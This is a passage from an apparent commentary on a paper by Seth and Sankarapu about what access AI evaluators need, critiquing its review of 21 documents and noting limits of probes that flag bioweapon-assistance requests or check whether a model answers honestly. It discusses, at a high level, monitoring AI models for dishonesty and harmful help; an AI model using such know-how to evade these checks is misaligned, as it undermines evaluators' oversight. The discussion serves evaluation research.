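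No published reply to the paper seems to have appeared by December 2026. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava, 2026) independently reaches the related conclusion that organisations usually lack enough evidence to make confident decisions about AI. Srivastava proposes that they judge a system partly by whether it can keep producing such evidence while in use.

The assessment of the 21 documents is open to challenge because Seth and Sankarapu checked only four against the original legal texts and acknowledge that deciding what access evaluators ought to have is partly a value judgement. Their remedy also depends on knowledge that evaluators are short of. Someone has to label examples correctly to train a probe that recognises requests for help with a biological weapon. Even if a probe shows that a model is answering honestly, it cannot show whether the protocol in the answer would work.
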